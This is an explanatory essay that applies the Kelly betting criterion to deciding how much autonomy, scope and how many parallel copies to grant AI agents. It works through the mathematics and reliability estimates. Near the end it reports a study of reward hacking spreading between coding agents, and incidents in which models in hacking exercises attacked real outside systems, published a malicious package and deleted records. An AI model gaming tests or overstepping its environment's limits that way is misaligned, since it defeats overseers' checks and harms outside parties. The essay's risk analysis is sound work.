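# The Kelly criterion as a rule for how much autonomy to grant an AI system

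## The Kelly criterion and what it maximises

When an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks without step-by-step instruction) does well with limited permissions, the organisation using it has to decide how much more to let it do. The organisation might let the agent change the live version of a program instead of only a test copy, or work unsupervised for a week instead of an hour. Each extension lets the agent do more useful work, but also increases what the organisation loses if the agent fails.

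The Kelly criterion is a formula for how much a gambler or investor should stake on a favourable bet that can be made repeatedly. It gives the fraction of their money to stake each time so that the money grows as fast as possible in the long run. Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, introduced it in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), a paper on communication theory. The mathematician Edward Thorp, who worked out how to beat blackjack by counting cards, heard of it from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and used it first in casinos and then in the stock market. In *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market* (2006), Thorp put the securities "bets" he had made with its help over thirty years at $80 billion.

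No AI laboratory or regulator appears to use the Kelly formula to set permissions. Applying it to AI autonomy is an analogy, and how well the analogy holds depends on what the formula maximises and what it assumes.

### The formula

A gambler's bankroll is the money available for betting, and the stake is the part of it risked on a single bet. The bet wins with probability p and loses with probability q = 1 − p. A win pays a profit of b times the stake, where b is the odds, and a loss costs the stake. The average gain per unit staked is pb − q, which gamblers call the edge.

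Suppose the gambler always stakes the same fraction f of whatever the bankroll has become. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + bf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After n bets, of which W won and L lost, a bankroll that began at X₀ stands at

X₀ (1 + bf)^W (1 − f)^L

whatever order the wins and losses came in. Logarithms turn this product into a sum, and for sums of many independent terms there is the law of large numbers. The average change per bet in the logarithm of the bankroll, its growth rate, is (W/n) ln(1 + bf) + (L/n) ln(1 − f). As the bets pile up, W/n settles on p and L/n on q, so the growth rate settles on

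g(f) = p ln(1 + bf) + q ln(1 − f)

The best fraction is where the slope of this curve, pb/(1 + bf) − q/(1 − f), equals zero. Multiplying out gives pb(1 − f) = q(1 + bf), and because p and q add up to one this shrinks to pb − q = bf. Hence

f* = (pb − q)/b = p − q/b

The slope falls as f rises, so there is only one peak. Staking f* is called "full Kelly". If the edge is zero or negative, the right stake is zero.

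The formula is edge divided by odds. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly* (Ziemba, 2016) lists five bets that all have an edge of 14%. At even money, where the gambler wins 57% of the time, the formula gives a stake of 14% of the bankroll. At odds of five to one, where he wins 19% of the time, it gives 2.8%. A long shot with the same average profit should get a much smaller stake because the losing runs between wins are longer.

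The usual teaching example is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and pays even money. Here b = 1 and f* = 0.6 − 0.4 = 20%. The growth rate at that stake is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, or about 2.0% per flip. *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Haghani and Dewey, 2017) calculates the result of starting with $25 and betting 20% of the current bankroll on each of 300 flips. The other rows below use the same arithmetic. The median is the outcome with 180 heads and 120 tails.

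| Fraction staked on each flip | Growth rate per flip | Median bankroll after 300 flips | Average bankroll after 300 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5% | about $2,280 | about $9,500 |
| 20% | 2.0% | $10,504 | about $3.2 million |
| 40% | −0.2% | about $12 | about $266 billion |
| 100% | minus infinity | $0 | about $14 trillion trillion |

The last two columns diverge very quickly. At a stake of 40%, one win and one loss leave the gambler with 1.4 × 0.6 = 0.84 of what he had, and the surplus of heads does not quite make up for this. The median player loses half his money, while the average climbs into the billions because a few players had extremely many heads. Staking everything gives the highest average wealth, but the gambler has only a 0.6% chance of surviving ten flips. Each survivor has 1,024 times the starting sum, so the average after ten flips is about six times that sum. Nearly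 everybody else is ruined, in the plain sense that they have nothing left to bet.

Above the Kelly fraction, growth declines until it reaches zero at a break-even stake, which is about 39% for this coin. Thorp shows that if a gambler persistently stakes more than this, the bankroll will, with probability one, eventually fall below any given positive amount. For a coin that wins 53% of the time, he gives a best stake of 6% and a break-even point just under 12%. Even at the best stake, the money takes about 385 bets to double. In both cases, staking roughly twice the Kelly fraction produces no growth, the same as not betting. Many practitioners therefore stake only a fixed share of f*, which is known as fractional Kelly.

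### What Kelly and Breiman proved

Kelly studied gambling mainly to find a meaning for a noisy channel's transmission rate that did not depend on coding. Shannon had defined this rate and shown that suitably coded messages could travel at it with hardly any errors. Kelly imagined a gambler who gets the results of ball games before the bookmakers do, over a private wire that sometimes garbles them. The fastest rate at which this gambler's money can grow equals the wire's transmission rate. For a wire that is right 60% of the time, both rates are 0.029 bits per game, which is the 2.0% of the coin example in different units.

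Kelly also proved the property that made the rule famous. If two gamblers play a game that never ends, one staking f* and the other any different fixed fraction, then with probability one the first eventually gets ahead and stays ahead. Kelly noted that his proof covered only rivals who also divide their money in a fixed way, and he left open whether a scheme that varied the stake with time or past results might do better.

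In 1961 the statistician Leo Breiman closed most of that gap with *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, which allowed the rival any strategy and compared the two bettors in two ways. The first was the time needed to reach a target fortune. As the target grows, the strategy that maximises the expected logarithm of wealth reaches it in the least expected time, to within a bounded amount. The second was the size of the fortune after n bets. No strategy outgrows the log-maximising one without limit, and if the rival's strategy does not come close to it in the long run, the ratio of the log-maximiser's fortune to the rival's goes to infinity. Later writers call such rivals "essentially different". The term excludes someone who bets eccentrically for the first ten rounds and then follows the log-maximising strategy, since that person falls behind only by a fixed factor.

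Breiman also looked at games of fixed length. If a gambler has exactly n tosses and wants the best chance of reaching some sum by the end, full Kelly is not the best policy. The best policy involves manoeuvring towards favourable positions, and it does not depend on p so long as the coin is favourable. But the difference between the two policies' chances of success shrinks to zero as n grows. The Kelly rule is also optimal, in one sense, for a single bet. Ferguson's *The Kelly Betting System for Favorable Games* describes a 1980 result of Bell and Cover in which two players each start with a dollar, may first swap it for any fair gamble, and then bet on the same flip. The richer player wins, and staking the Kelly fraction is part of an optimal strategy.

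These theorems assume that the gambler knows p and b and makes a great many independent bets, conditions that a casino meets fairly well. Kelly conceded that if play stopped after N bets, the right stake would depend on how the gambler weighs being broke against having a fortune. The theory does not cover a failure that ends the game for everyone, such as the harm to civilisation that some people fear from AI.

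The criterion also applies only if the gambler reinvests his winnings. Kelly gives the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest what he wins. Each week he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return, rather than maximise the expected logarithm of his wealth. Compounding makes heavy losses so damaging because the gambler also loses everything the lost money would have earned.

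The simple Kelly formula also assumes that a bettor can lose no more than the stake. Thorp notes that this often fails in financial markets, where a trader who borrows, or who sells shares he does not own, can lose far more than he put down. If a losing bet costs a units for each unit staked, the formula becomes f* = (pb − qa)/(ab), which helps only if a is known and finite. The theory further assumes that a gambler can stake any amount. A minimum bet makes literal ruin possible even for a careful gambler, though Thorp reports that the probability is negligible when the minimum is small relative to the starting bankroll.

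### Logarithmic utility and the quarrel with Samuelson

None of this settles whether a sensible person should follow the rule, and the economist Paul Samuelson argued for several decades that most should not. His objection uses the standard theory of choice under risk, in which a person has a utility function that assigns a value to each level of wealth, and chooses the option with the highest expected utility. For someone with logarithmic utility, every doubling of wealth is worth the same, whether from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $1 million to $2 million. Such a person already wants to maximise the expected logarithm of wealth, so full Kelly is right for them whether they make one bet or a million. Someone who is more or less averse to losses has a different best stake.

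Samuelson accepted the theorems. In *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), he granted that the rule makes it "virtually certain" that one ends a long sequence richer than otherwise, but denied that this makes the rule optimal, or even approximately optimal, for people whose utility is a power of wealth, however long the sequence. He repeated the argument in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979), again conceding that the log-maximiser will beat him with odds that approach certainty. His later paper *The Backward Art of Investing Money* limits the advice to people with logarithmic utility.

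Samuelson's letters to Ziemba compare three investors with different attitudes to risk. Dick has logarithmic utility. Harriet is more cautious, with utility −1/w, where w is wealth, and Tom is bolder, with utility equal to the square root of w. If a share is equally likely to quadruple or fall to a quarter of its price, Harriet puts two ninths of her money into it, Dick half and Tom all of it. By the same reasoning, Harriet would stake about 10% of her bankroll on the 60% coin, Dick 20% and Tom about 38%, which is almost at the break-even point, where long-run growth is zero.

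If Harriet and Dick bet on the same flips, Harriet is ahead after 300 flips in about one history out of five, and after 3,000 in about 0.3% of histories. Dick is almost certain to finish ahead in the long run, as Kelly and Breiman proved. But Harriet wants to keep the average of 1/w as low as possible. If she also staked 20%, each flip would multiply that average by 0.6/1.2 + 0.4/0.8, which is exactly 1, so playing this favourable game at full Kelly would be worth no more to her than not playing, however many flips she played. At a 10% stake, the average falls by about 1% with every flip. Samuelson is therefore right about Harriet, and this doesn't contradict the theorem about who finishes ahead.

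Both statements can be true because "almost surely ahead" describes only the probability that Dick ends up richer, while average utility also depends on the size of the gap when he doesn't. Samuelson attacked the expectation that these exceptions stop mattering as they become rarer. The chance of an unusually bad share of heads shrinks exponentially with the number of flips, but the harm such a share does to a compounding bankroll grows exponentially, and for Harriet it grows fast enough to offset the falling probability.

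*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner, 2025) generalises this point in a theorem. For the family of utility functions that includes Tom's, Dick's and Harriet's, expected utility over a long horizon depends almost entirely on histories with one particular frequency of good and bad outcomes. Except with logarithmic utility, this differs from the frequency that will almost certainly occur. Each investor bets like a Kelly gambler who expects the dominant frequency. On the 60% coin, Harriet bets as if heads came up 55% of the time, and Tom as if it came up 69% of the time. The paper takes no position on whether such improbable histories should govern a decision.

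Defenders of the rule have mostly stopped claiming that repetition alone makes it rational for everyone. The forum post *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility* argues that most of the popular arguments fail for the same reason. A person who values every dollar equally should stake everything on a single favourable flip, and repeating the flip a hundred times does not change that. Anyone who rejects this strategy does not value every dollar equally. The post accepts that the rule maximises the median outcome, but argues that the median is generally a poor guide to risk because it ignores how bad the worst 49% of cases are. It still considers Kelly a decent rule of thumb, because people's utility does seem to be roughly logarithmic in money.

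Ziemba, who has used the rule in futures markets and at racetracks, calls Samuelson's points theoretically correct and illustrates one of them with a simulation. He simulated 1,000 gamblers, each making 700 bets at full Kelly with an edge of 14% on every bet. 870 finished ahead and 166 multiplied their money more than a hundredfold, but the unluckiest turned $1,000 into $18. Ziemba still agrees with Harry Markowitz, the founder of portfolio theory, that if one investor's wealth passes another's at some moment and stays above it for ever, it is fair to say that the first investor does better in the long run. On this view, that does not oblige anyone with a finite life and bills to pay to copy the first investor.

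The Kelly formula gives the bet size that makes a bankroll grow fastest. Anyone who adopts it for another purpose has to argue separately that their goal is growth, or something close to logarithmic utility.

### How people bet when they know the odds

Haghani and Dewey tested whether people size their bets well without a formula, and they made the task easy. They gave 61 people, mostly students of economics and finance and young professionals at financial firms, $25 each and thirty minutes to bet on a simulated coin. The instructions stated in bold type that the coin would land heads 60% of the time. Players could stake any amount on either side and would receive a cheque for their final balance, up to a ceiling of $250 that they learned of only when a bet might take them to it. In the experimenters' simulations, a player who bet a constant fraction of the bankroll on heads, anywhere from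 10% to 20%, had a 95% chance of reaching the ceiling.

Only 21% reached it, and 28% went bust, defined as finishing with less than $2. The average payout was $91. Eighteen of the 61 players staked everything on a single flip at some point. Two thirds bet on tails at least once, and 29 players did so more than five times, although the coin landed heads on 59.6% of 7,253 flips, in line with the stated odds. Some doubled their stakes after losses to try to win the money back. Five had heard of the Kelly criterion, and two of those still did badly.

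These figures call for some caution. The sample was small, and the $25 was neither the players' own money nor their whole wealth, so they could reasonably take more risk with it than the formula implies. Some may also have doubted the coin's stated bias, though three quarters of those who answered the question said they believed it. But none of this justifies betting on tails, and the cap on the payout left little to gain from staking everything.

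By contrast, *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* reports an experiment in which people's choices fitted something close to logarithmic utility when gains and losses multiplied their wealth. The same people moved towards linear utility when gains and losses were added instead. People may therefore have roughly the right taste for risk and still size their bets badly. Haghani and Dewey's betting records are consistent with that. The average stake was 15% of the bankroll, well inside the range that would have reached the ceiling 95% of the time, but players staked far too little on some flips and far too much on others.

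## Turning a bet size into a grant of autonomy

To apply the formula to an AI agent, an organisation must put a number on each part of the bet. The bankroll is the most the organisation could lose and still carry on. The stake is the part of the bankroll it would lose if the agent failed, given what it currently lets the agent do. The odds, b, keep their meaning, and q becomes the failure rate, the probability that one unit of work loses the stake. The formula then gives the share of the bankroll to expose, and the organisation adjusts the agent's scope until the stake matches that share. Scope covers everything the agent can affect: its permissions, the time it works unsupervised, the number of copies running and the capabilities available to it.

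No published work appears to carry out this whole translation. The closest precedent is *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), by two Federal Reserve researchers. It starts from the formula banks use for the expected loss on a loan, which multiplies the probability of default by the share of the debt lost in a default and by the amount owed. For an agent, it multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by its "blast radius", meaning how much the action can reach. The probability of a harmful action corresponds to q, and severity and blast radius together correspond to the stake. The product measures expected harm, but it cannot give the size of a bet because it has no term for what the agent earns.

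### Putting numbers on the bet

The useful measure of the stake is the loss that remains after every attempt at recovery. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026) define it this way in *The Irreversibility Budget*, which proposes software that keeps a running account of the losses a company's agents could cause. A cancelled draft order and a signed long-term contract may have the same face value but leave very different losses. In their simulation of purchasing agents, a company loses an average of 25% of a purchase's value after recovery, but one purchase in twenty loses more than 52%. They charge every purchase at the higher figure. An organisation that used the average would set the stake at less than half as much.

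To calculate the odds, b, we have to estimate what successful work is worth. Suppose fixing a software bug saves $200 of an engineer's time, and the agent fixing it has access to a database whose loss would cost $20,000. Then b is 200/20,000, or 0.01. Values this small are probably common, because an agent often needs access to something far more valuable than the task it is doing. The failure rate has to be estimated from the agent's track record, which is a separate statistical problem.

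The bankroll is the hardest part to measure. A company could use its cash reserves, or the loss at which its lenders would withdraw, but money cannot undo many of the harms an agent can cause, such as disclosing medical records. Nagaraj and Lee hold that agentic systems have no analogue of bank capital, the reserve from which a bank covers unexpected losses. They describe an agent's risk by the set of safeguards that would make its deployment acceptable, rather than by a sum of money. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler allow the loss from an action to be a list of numbers when money, data, downtime and legal exposure have no common unit. The Kelly formula requires a single number, so someone has to decide how much weight to give each kind of loss.

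The mapping also fits gains poorly. A gambler adds each win to the bankroll, and the argument for maximising growth depends on that. An agent that saves an engineer an hour does not increase the loss its owner could survive unless the owner turns the hour into money and keeps it. Since failures reduce the bankroll in full but only part of the gain from a success reaches it, a cautious user of the formula would count only that part in b.

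Finally, the formula assumes only two outcomes, but an agent's work can have many. Most of the agent's mistakes waste a little time, while a few could lose everything within its reach. An organisation that knew the size and probability of each possible loss could search numerically for the scope that maximises the expected logarithm of the bankroll. If it uses the simple formula, it should define failure as the large loss and subtract the cost of routine mistakes from the average gain.

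### Autonomy, capability and steps in scope

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability. They define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and distinguish five levels by the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the user still does |
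|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and makes the decisions; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares planning and execution, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences while the agent plans and executes |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off consequential actions and removes obstacles, such as a missing password |
| 5 | Observer | Watches the activity log and can shut the agent down |

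The same model can work at any of these levels. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Feng and colleagues also separate autonomy from agency, which depends largely on the tools an agent can use. An agent that runs all day without supervision but can only operate a calculator has high autonomy and low agency.

In the terms of the bet, the user's role mainly affects the failure rate, because an approver can stop a bad action before it happens. Tools mainly affect the stake, because they determine what a bad action can reach. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same distinction by treating reversibility as a property of the action, whoever authorises it. Promoting an agent from level 4 to level 5 with the same tools therefore doesn't change what a single action can reach, but it lets more bad actions through and gives each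 more time to do harm. How much difference this makes depends on how carefully the approver was checking. Feng and colleagues warn that users who lose interest may approve everything, in which case level 4 offers little more protection than level 5.

Risk and autonomy also vary separately in usage data. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company's model Claude rated nearly a million agent actions from 1 to 10 on both. Moving containers of metallic sodium in a laboratory scored 4.8 for risk and 2.9 for autonomy, while routine checks on a computer system scored 1.1 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy. The ratings are rough, and some of the actions may have been simulated.

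*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that ExxonMobil staff developed for approving agents. Reviewers first rate what a system can do, which sets a ceiling on its permitted autonomy. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable and lower the permitted autonomy one level at a time until it is. A coding agent that commits changes to a version-controlled repository can qualify for more autonomy than an equally capable agent that sends commands to a chemical process, because programmers can restore the old code.

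The Kelly formula gives a fraction that can take any value, so it suits the dimensions of scope that an organisation can adjust smoothly, such as a spending limit, the time between checks and, for a large fleet, the number of copies. Users already extend some of these gradually as they gain experience. In Anthropic's data on its coding agent Claude Code, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, so many had apparently moved from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that better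 models were not the only cause.

Other grants cannot be increased gradually. An agent either has write access to the live database or it does not, and moving from one of Feng's levels to the next removes a whole kind of check. An organisation can allow the new permission on a few tasks first, but this reduces the stake only if the possible loss grows with the number of tasks. If a single command can delete the database, the whole database is at stake from the first task. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions in its sample were irreversible, but a few such actions could account for most of an organisation's stake.

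A jump also changes the work, so the old failure rate may no longer apply. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate, and that the certificate lapse when the agent's tools or environment change. In real products, even the current level can be hard to state. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five levels to 30 widely used agents. It placed chat assistants mostly at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 and 5, but ChatGPT Agent ranged from level 2 to 4 within one interface.

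### A running example

The following case is constructed, and later parts of the argument return to it. An agent does work that gains 1% of the amount exposed when it succeeds and loses the whole amount when it fails, so b = 0.01. The formula becomes

f* = p − q/0.01 = 1 − 101q

| Failure rate | Share of bankroll to expose | Growth rate per task | Tasks needed to double the bankroll |
|---|---|---|---|
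| 0.1% | 89.9% | 0.66% | about 100 |
| 0.5% | 49.5% | 0.15% | about 460 |
| 0.9% | 9.1% | 0.004% | about 16,000 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | never |

The agent succeeds at least 99% of the time in every row, but the recommended stake ranges from nine tenths of the bankroll to nothing. Each additional failure per thousand tasks lowers the stake by about ten percentage points. If the agent's success rate falls from 99.5% to 99.1%, the stake falls from 49.5% to 9.1%. The same drop of 0.4 percentage points in the chance of heads on the 60% coin lowers the stake only from 20% to 19.2%.

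When gains are small and losses are rare but large, the amount to expose depends almost wholly on the ratio of q to b, so halving the gain reduces it about as much as doubling the failure rate. The failure rate is harder to estimate, because the organisation observes the gain every time the agent succeeds but might wait hundreds of tasks for the first failure. An error in q is therefore likely, and it can be expensive. If the organisation believes q is 0.5% and exposes 49.5% of its bankroll, it expects to double its money in about 460 tasks. If the true rate is 0.9%, the bankroll instead shrinks by about 0.13% per task and halves in roughly 550 tasks.

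The example also shows how to decide on permissions that can only be granted in large steps. At a failure rate of 0.9%, growth is highest at an exposure of 9.1% and falls to zero at about 17.6%. If the next available permission would expose 15% of the bankroll, granting it still produces some growth, though less than the ideal grant. If it would expose 20%, the organisation does better to refuse it, even though the agent makes money on average.

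### What counts as one bet

A gambler learns the result of each bet before placing the next. For an AI deployment, one bet therefore lasts until the organisation finds out whether the work succeeded and has a chance to change the agent's scope. If an agent completes a hundred tasks between reviews, each with a 0.5% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure before the next review is 39%. The organisation cannot reduce the later stakes after an early loss, so the tasks behave like a hundred bets placed at once.

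Copies working in parallel raise the same problem. At q = 0.5%, the formula gives one copy 49.5% of the bankroll, so three copies would expose 148.5%, more than the organisation has. *Diversification and limited information in the Kelly game* (2008) considers a gambler who plays M independent even-money games simultaneously. The best stake on each game is less than 1/M of the bankroll, because all M will eventually lose in the same round, and a gambler who had staked everything would be ruined.

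Copies of a model are unlikely to fail independently. In the extreme case where they always fail together, they amount to a single bet and have to share the stake that one copy would have received. *Generalized framework for applying the Kelly criterion to stock markets* (2018) gets this result for two identical, perfectly correlated stocks, each of which receives half the single-stock fraction.

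Most cases lie in between. For small stakes, the growth rate is approximately the average return minus half the variance of the return. Let each copy's work have an average return μ and a variance σ² per unit staked, and let r be the correlation between the outcomes of any two copies. If N copies each have a stake f, the growth rate is about

Nfμ − ½Nf²σ²[1 + (N − 1)r]

and it is highest when

f = (μ/σ²) / [1 + (N − 1)r]

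One copy working alone would get a stake of roughly μ/σ², so with N copies, each copy's stake f is that amount divided by 1 + (N − 1)r. As the number of copies grows, the total exposure, Nf, levels off near the single-copy stake divided by r.

Medo, Yeung and Zhang (2008), in *How to quantify the influence of correlations on investment diversification*, express the same result as an effective number of bets. If every pair of bets has correlation r, N bets are equivalent to N/[1 + (N − 1)r] independent ones, a number that never exceeds 1/r. They calculated that the 30 stocks in the Dow Jones index, with an average correlation of 0.32, were equivalent to about three independent stocks.

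In the running example at a failure rate of 0.9%, one copy gets 9.1% of the bankroll. With a correlation of 0.2, ten copies get about 3.3% each, or 33% altogether. A hundred copies get 0.44% each, or 44% altogether, and no number of copies takes the total above 45.5%. These totals are too high for some kinds of failure, because the approximation uses only the variance, which understates the harm from a rare loss that hits every copy. If the correlation comes from a rare fault that makes all the copies fail at once, an exact calculation for a very large fleet gives a total of about 33%, rather than 45.5%.

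Overestimating a correlation is safer than underestimating it. Medo and colleagues simulated an investor who misjudges a true correlation of 0.2. Overestimating it reduced growth slightly, but an investor who assumed no correlation could lose money over time.

Failures are likely to be highly correlated across AI agents, even across different products. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents in their index rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, so a fault in one family could affect many products. Nagaraj and Lee prove that, in their mathematical model, the risk per agent cannot fall below a certain level when agents share an AI model, however large the fleet. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested an old remedy from software engineering, in which separate teams write the same program in the hope that their errors will differ. Of the 146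 pairs of programs in different languages for which a correlation existed, 81 failed on exactly the same tests. Using different coding agents did not eliminate shared failures either, although many of those pairs failed differently.

Agents can also fail together by reacting to the same event, even if they don't make the same mistake. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler simulated fifty purchasing agents, each with a limit of $50,000 per order, at a company willing to risk $250,000 in a day. When a supplier's price alert prompted them all to buy, every order stayed within its limit, but together they exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With a thousand agents, the factor was 48. Halting the agents once losses reached the company's limit came too late, because losses showed up only after the purchases had gone through. Losses ended 3% above the limit even when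 they were reported instantly, and at 2.2 times the limit when reports were delayed. The simulation builds in the shared trigger, so it cannot show how often such events occur, but it shows that limits on individual agents do not cap the total.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The correlation between agents also depends on what they can read of one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each model session that submitted work as an agent. Reward hacking means getting a passing grade by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade tricks to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the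 task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the wrong answer for that one input.

Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams with a shared file that listed each teammate's earlier code and labelled it accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In the first round, when the file was still empty and agents had no example to copy, 33% of the agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced most of this to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests counts as accepted.

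Catching cheats only partly stopped other agents from copying them. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the file cheated too. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Cheating also carried over to new work within a conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a second problem with an empty file, compared with 32% of those whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so starting a new session removed most of the difference.

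Vaid tested how far cheating could spread from one agent, using 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. With warnings from honest agents, it reached only 12%. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. On the other problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

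The effect also depended on the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which most of the experiments used, cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, and so did the other OpenAI models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see such a cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem. The cheats also caused no one any loss, so these rates are not values of q for a real deployment.

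They do show how an organisation could get both q and r wrong. If it tested GPT-5.6 Luna one session at a time, it would record cheating in 7% of cases and find no link between sessions. Once the sessions shared a file, one accepted cheat could make nearly all of them cheat together. An organisation that plans to run agents in teams therefore has to measure their failures in teams. It can also reduce the correlation by limiting how much of each other's unchecked work the agents see, but it then loses some of the benefit of collaboration.

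### Limits that nothing enforces

All of these calculations assume that the loss from a failure cannot exceed the stake. In a casino, a gambler can lose only the chips on the table. With an AI system, the limit depends on technical barriers, which may be missing without anybody knowing.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems while being tested in hacking exercises. In each exercise, a model had to retrieve a secret from a target machine in a fictional scenario. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Under the testers' assumptions, even a badly behaved model could not have harmed anything outside the exercise.

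In seven test runs, models attacked real targets. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the main public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar or greater severity.

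In their written reasoning, the models often described the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. Anthropic attributes the behaviour partly to this kind of biased reasoning and partly to recklessness, meaning a willingness to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. When its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model continued its attack and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The instructions described a limit on what the models could reach, but only a working barrier could have enforced it. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

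A modest error in the assumed stake can change the formula's answer from a large bet to none. In the running example with a failure rate of 0.5%, the formula gives 49.5% of the bankroll if a failure loses exactly the stake. If a failure loses twice the stake, the average gain of 0.00995 per unit staked no longer covers the average loss of 0.01, and the organisation should expose nothing.

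## Estimating reliability from a track record

In the running example, the formula exposes half the bankroll to an agent that fails in 0.5% of tasks and about a tenth to one that fails in 0.9%. An organisation cannot observe the failure rate directly and has to estimate it from the agent's track record, which is a count of successes and failures at the agent's present scope. The obvious estimate is failures divided by tasks, but this gives zero for any agent that has not yet failed, whether it has completed three tasks or three thousand. An organisation using this estimate would expose the whole bankroll to an agent that had succeeded at its first task.

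### From counted runs to a stake

Bayesian statistics avoids this by starting from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the organisation believes about the failure rate before it sees any results. Each result then updates the distribution. The simplest prior is uniform and treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n runs with k failures, the average of the updated distribution, called the posterior mean, is

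(k + 1)/(n + 2)

This estimate is the observed failure rate after adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. With no failures in n trials, it is 1/(n + 2).

A Kelly bettor can put this average straight into the formula. For any given stake, the growth rate (1 − q) ln(1 + bf) + q ln(1 − f) is a straight-line function of q, so averaging it over all the values that q might have gives the same answer as using the average q. In the running example, where f* = 1 − 101q, the stake after n clean runs is therefore

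f* = 1 − 101/(n + 2)

A more cautious organisation could replace the posterior mean with a 95% upper bound, the failure rate q at which an agent would have only a 5% chance of completing n tasks without a failure. This bound solves (1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05 and is roughly 3/n for long records. The table applies both methods to the running example.

| Clean runs | Posterior mean of q | Stake using the mean | 95% upper bound on q | Stake using the bound |
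|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.99% | 0 | 2.98% | 0 |
| 200 | 0.50% | 50% | 1.49% | 0 |
| 302 | 0.33% | 67% | 0.99% | 0.3% |
| 500 | 0.20% | 80% | 0.60% | 40% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 90% | 0.30% | 70% |

Under the first method, the stake is zero for 99 runs and then rises quickly. Under the second, it stays at zero for about 302 runs. No theorem about growth shows that 95% is the right level of caution, and that choice belongs with the other reasons for staking less than the formula gives.

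If one of the 200 runs fails, the posterior mean failure rate doubles to 2/202 and the stake returns to exactly zero. The observed failure rate of 0.5% would justify a stake of 49.5% if the organisation knew it was the true rate, but an agent that fails 1% of the time is also quite likely to have one failure in 200 runs. The organisation needs another 202 clean runs to get back to a stake of 50%. If the failure happened in live work, the organisation has also lost about half its bankroll.

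### How much the prior matters

The uniform prior has a mean of 50%, so an organisation that adopts it as a neutral starting point is assuming the agent will fail half its tasks. Statisticians usually use a beta prior, which acts like an imaginary record of α failures and β successes. After n clean runs, the posterior mean failure rate is α/(α + β + n), and the stake in the running example becomes positive once n exceeds 100α − β. Each imaginary failure therefore raises the number of clean runs required by 100, while each imaginary success lowers it by one.

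Another popular "neutral" choice, the Jeffreys prior, adds half a failure and half a success to the record. It allows the first stake after 50 clean runs and 75% after 200. After the same 200 runs, a prior with two failures and two successes gives 1%, and the uniform prior gives 50%. None of the three priors is unreasonable. After 1,000 clean runs their stakes are closer, at 95%, 80% and 90% respectively, but by then the organisation has already made its most difficult decisions.

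The number of runs needed also depends on the odds. Under the uniform prior, the Kelly criterion first allows a stake after about 1/b clean runs, where 1/b is the ratio of the possible loss to the gain. An agent that saves $200 per task and could destroy a $20,000 database needs about 100 clean runs. If losing the database would cost $20 million, it needs about 100,000. Using the 95% bound instead triples both numbers. A few hundred tests can justify letting an agent risk a modest loss, but they provide almost no evidence about whether it should have access to something worth 100,000 times as much as the task.

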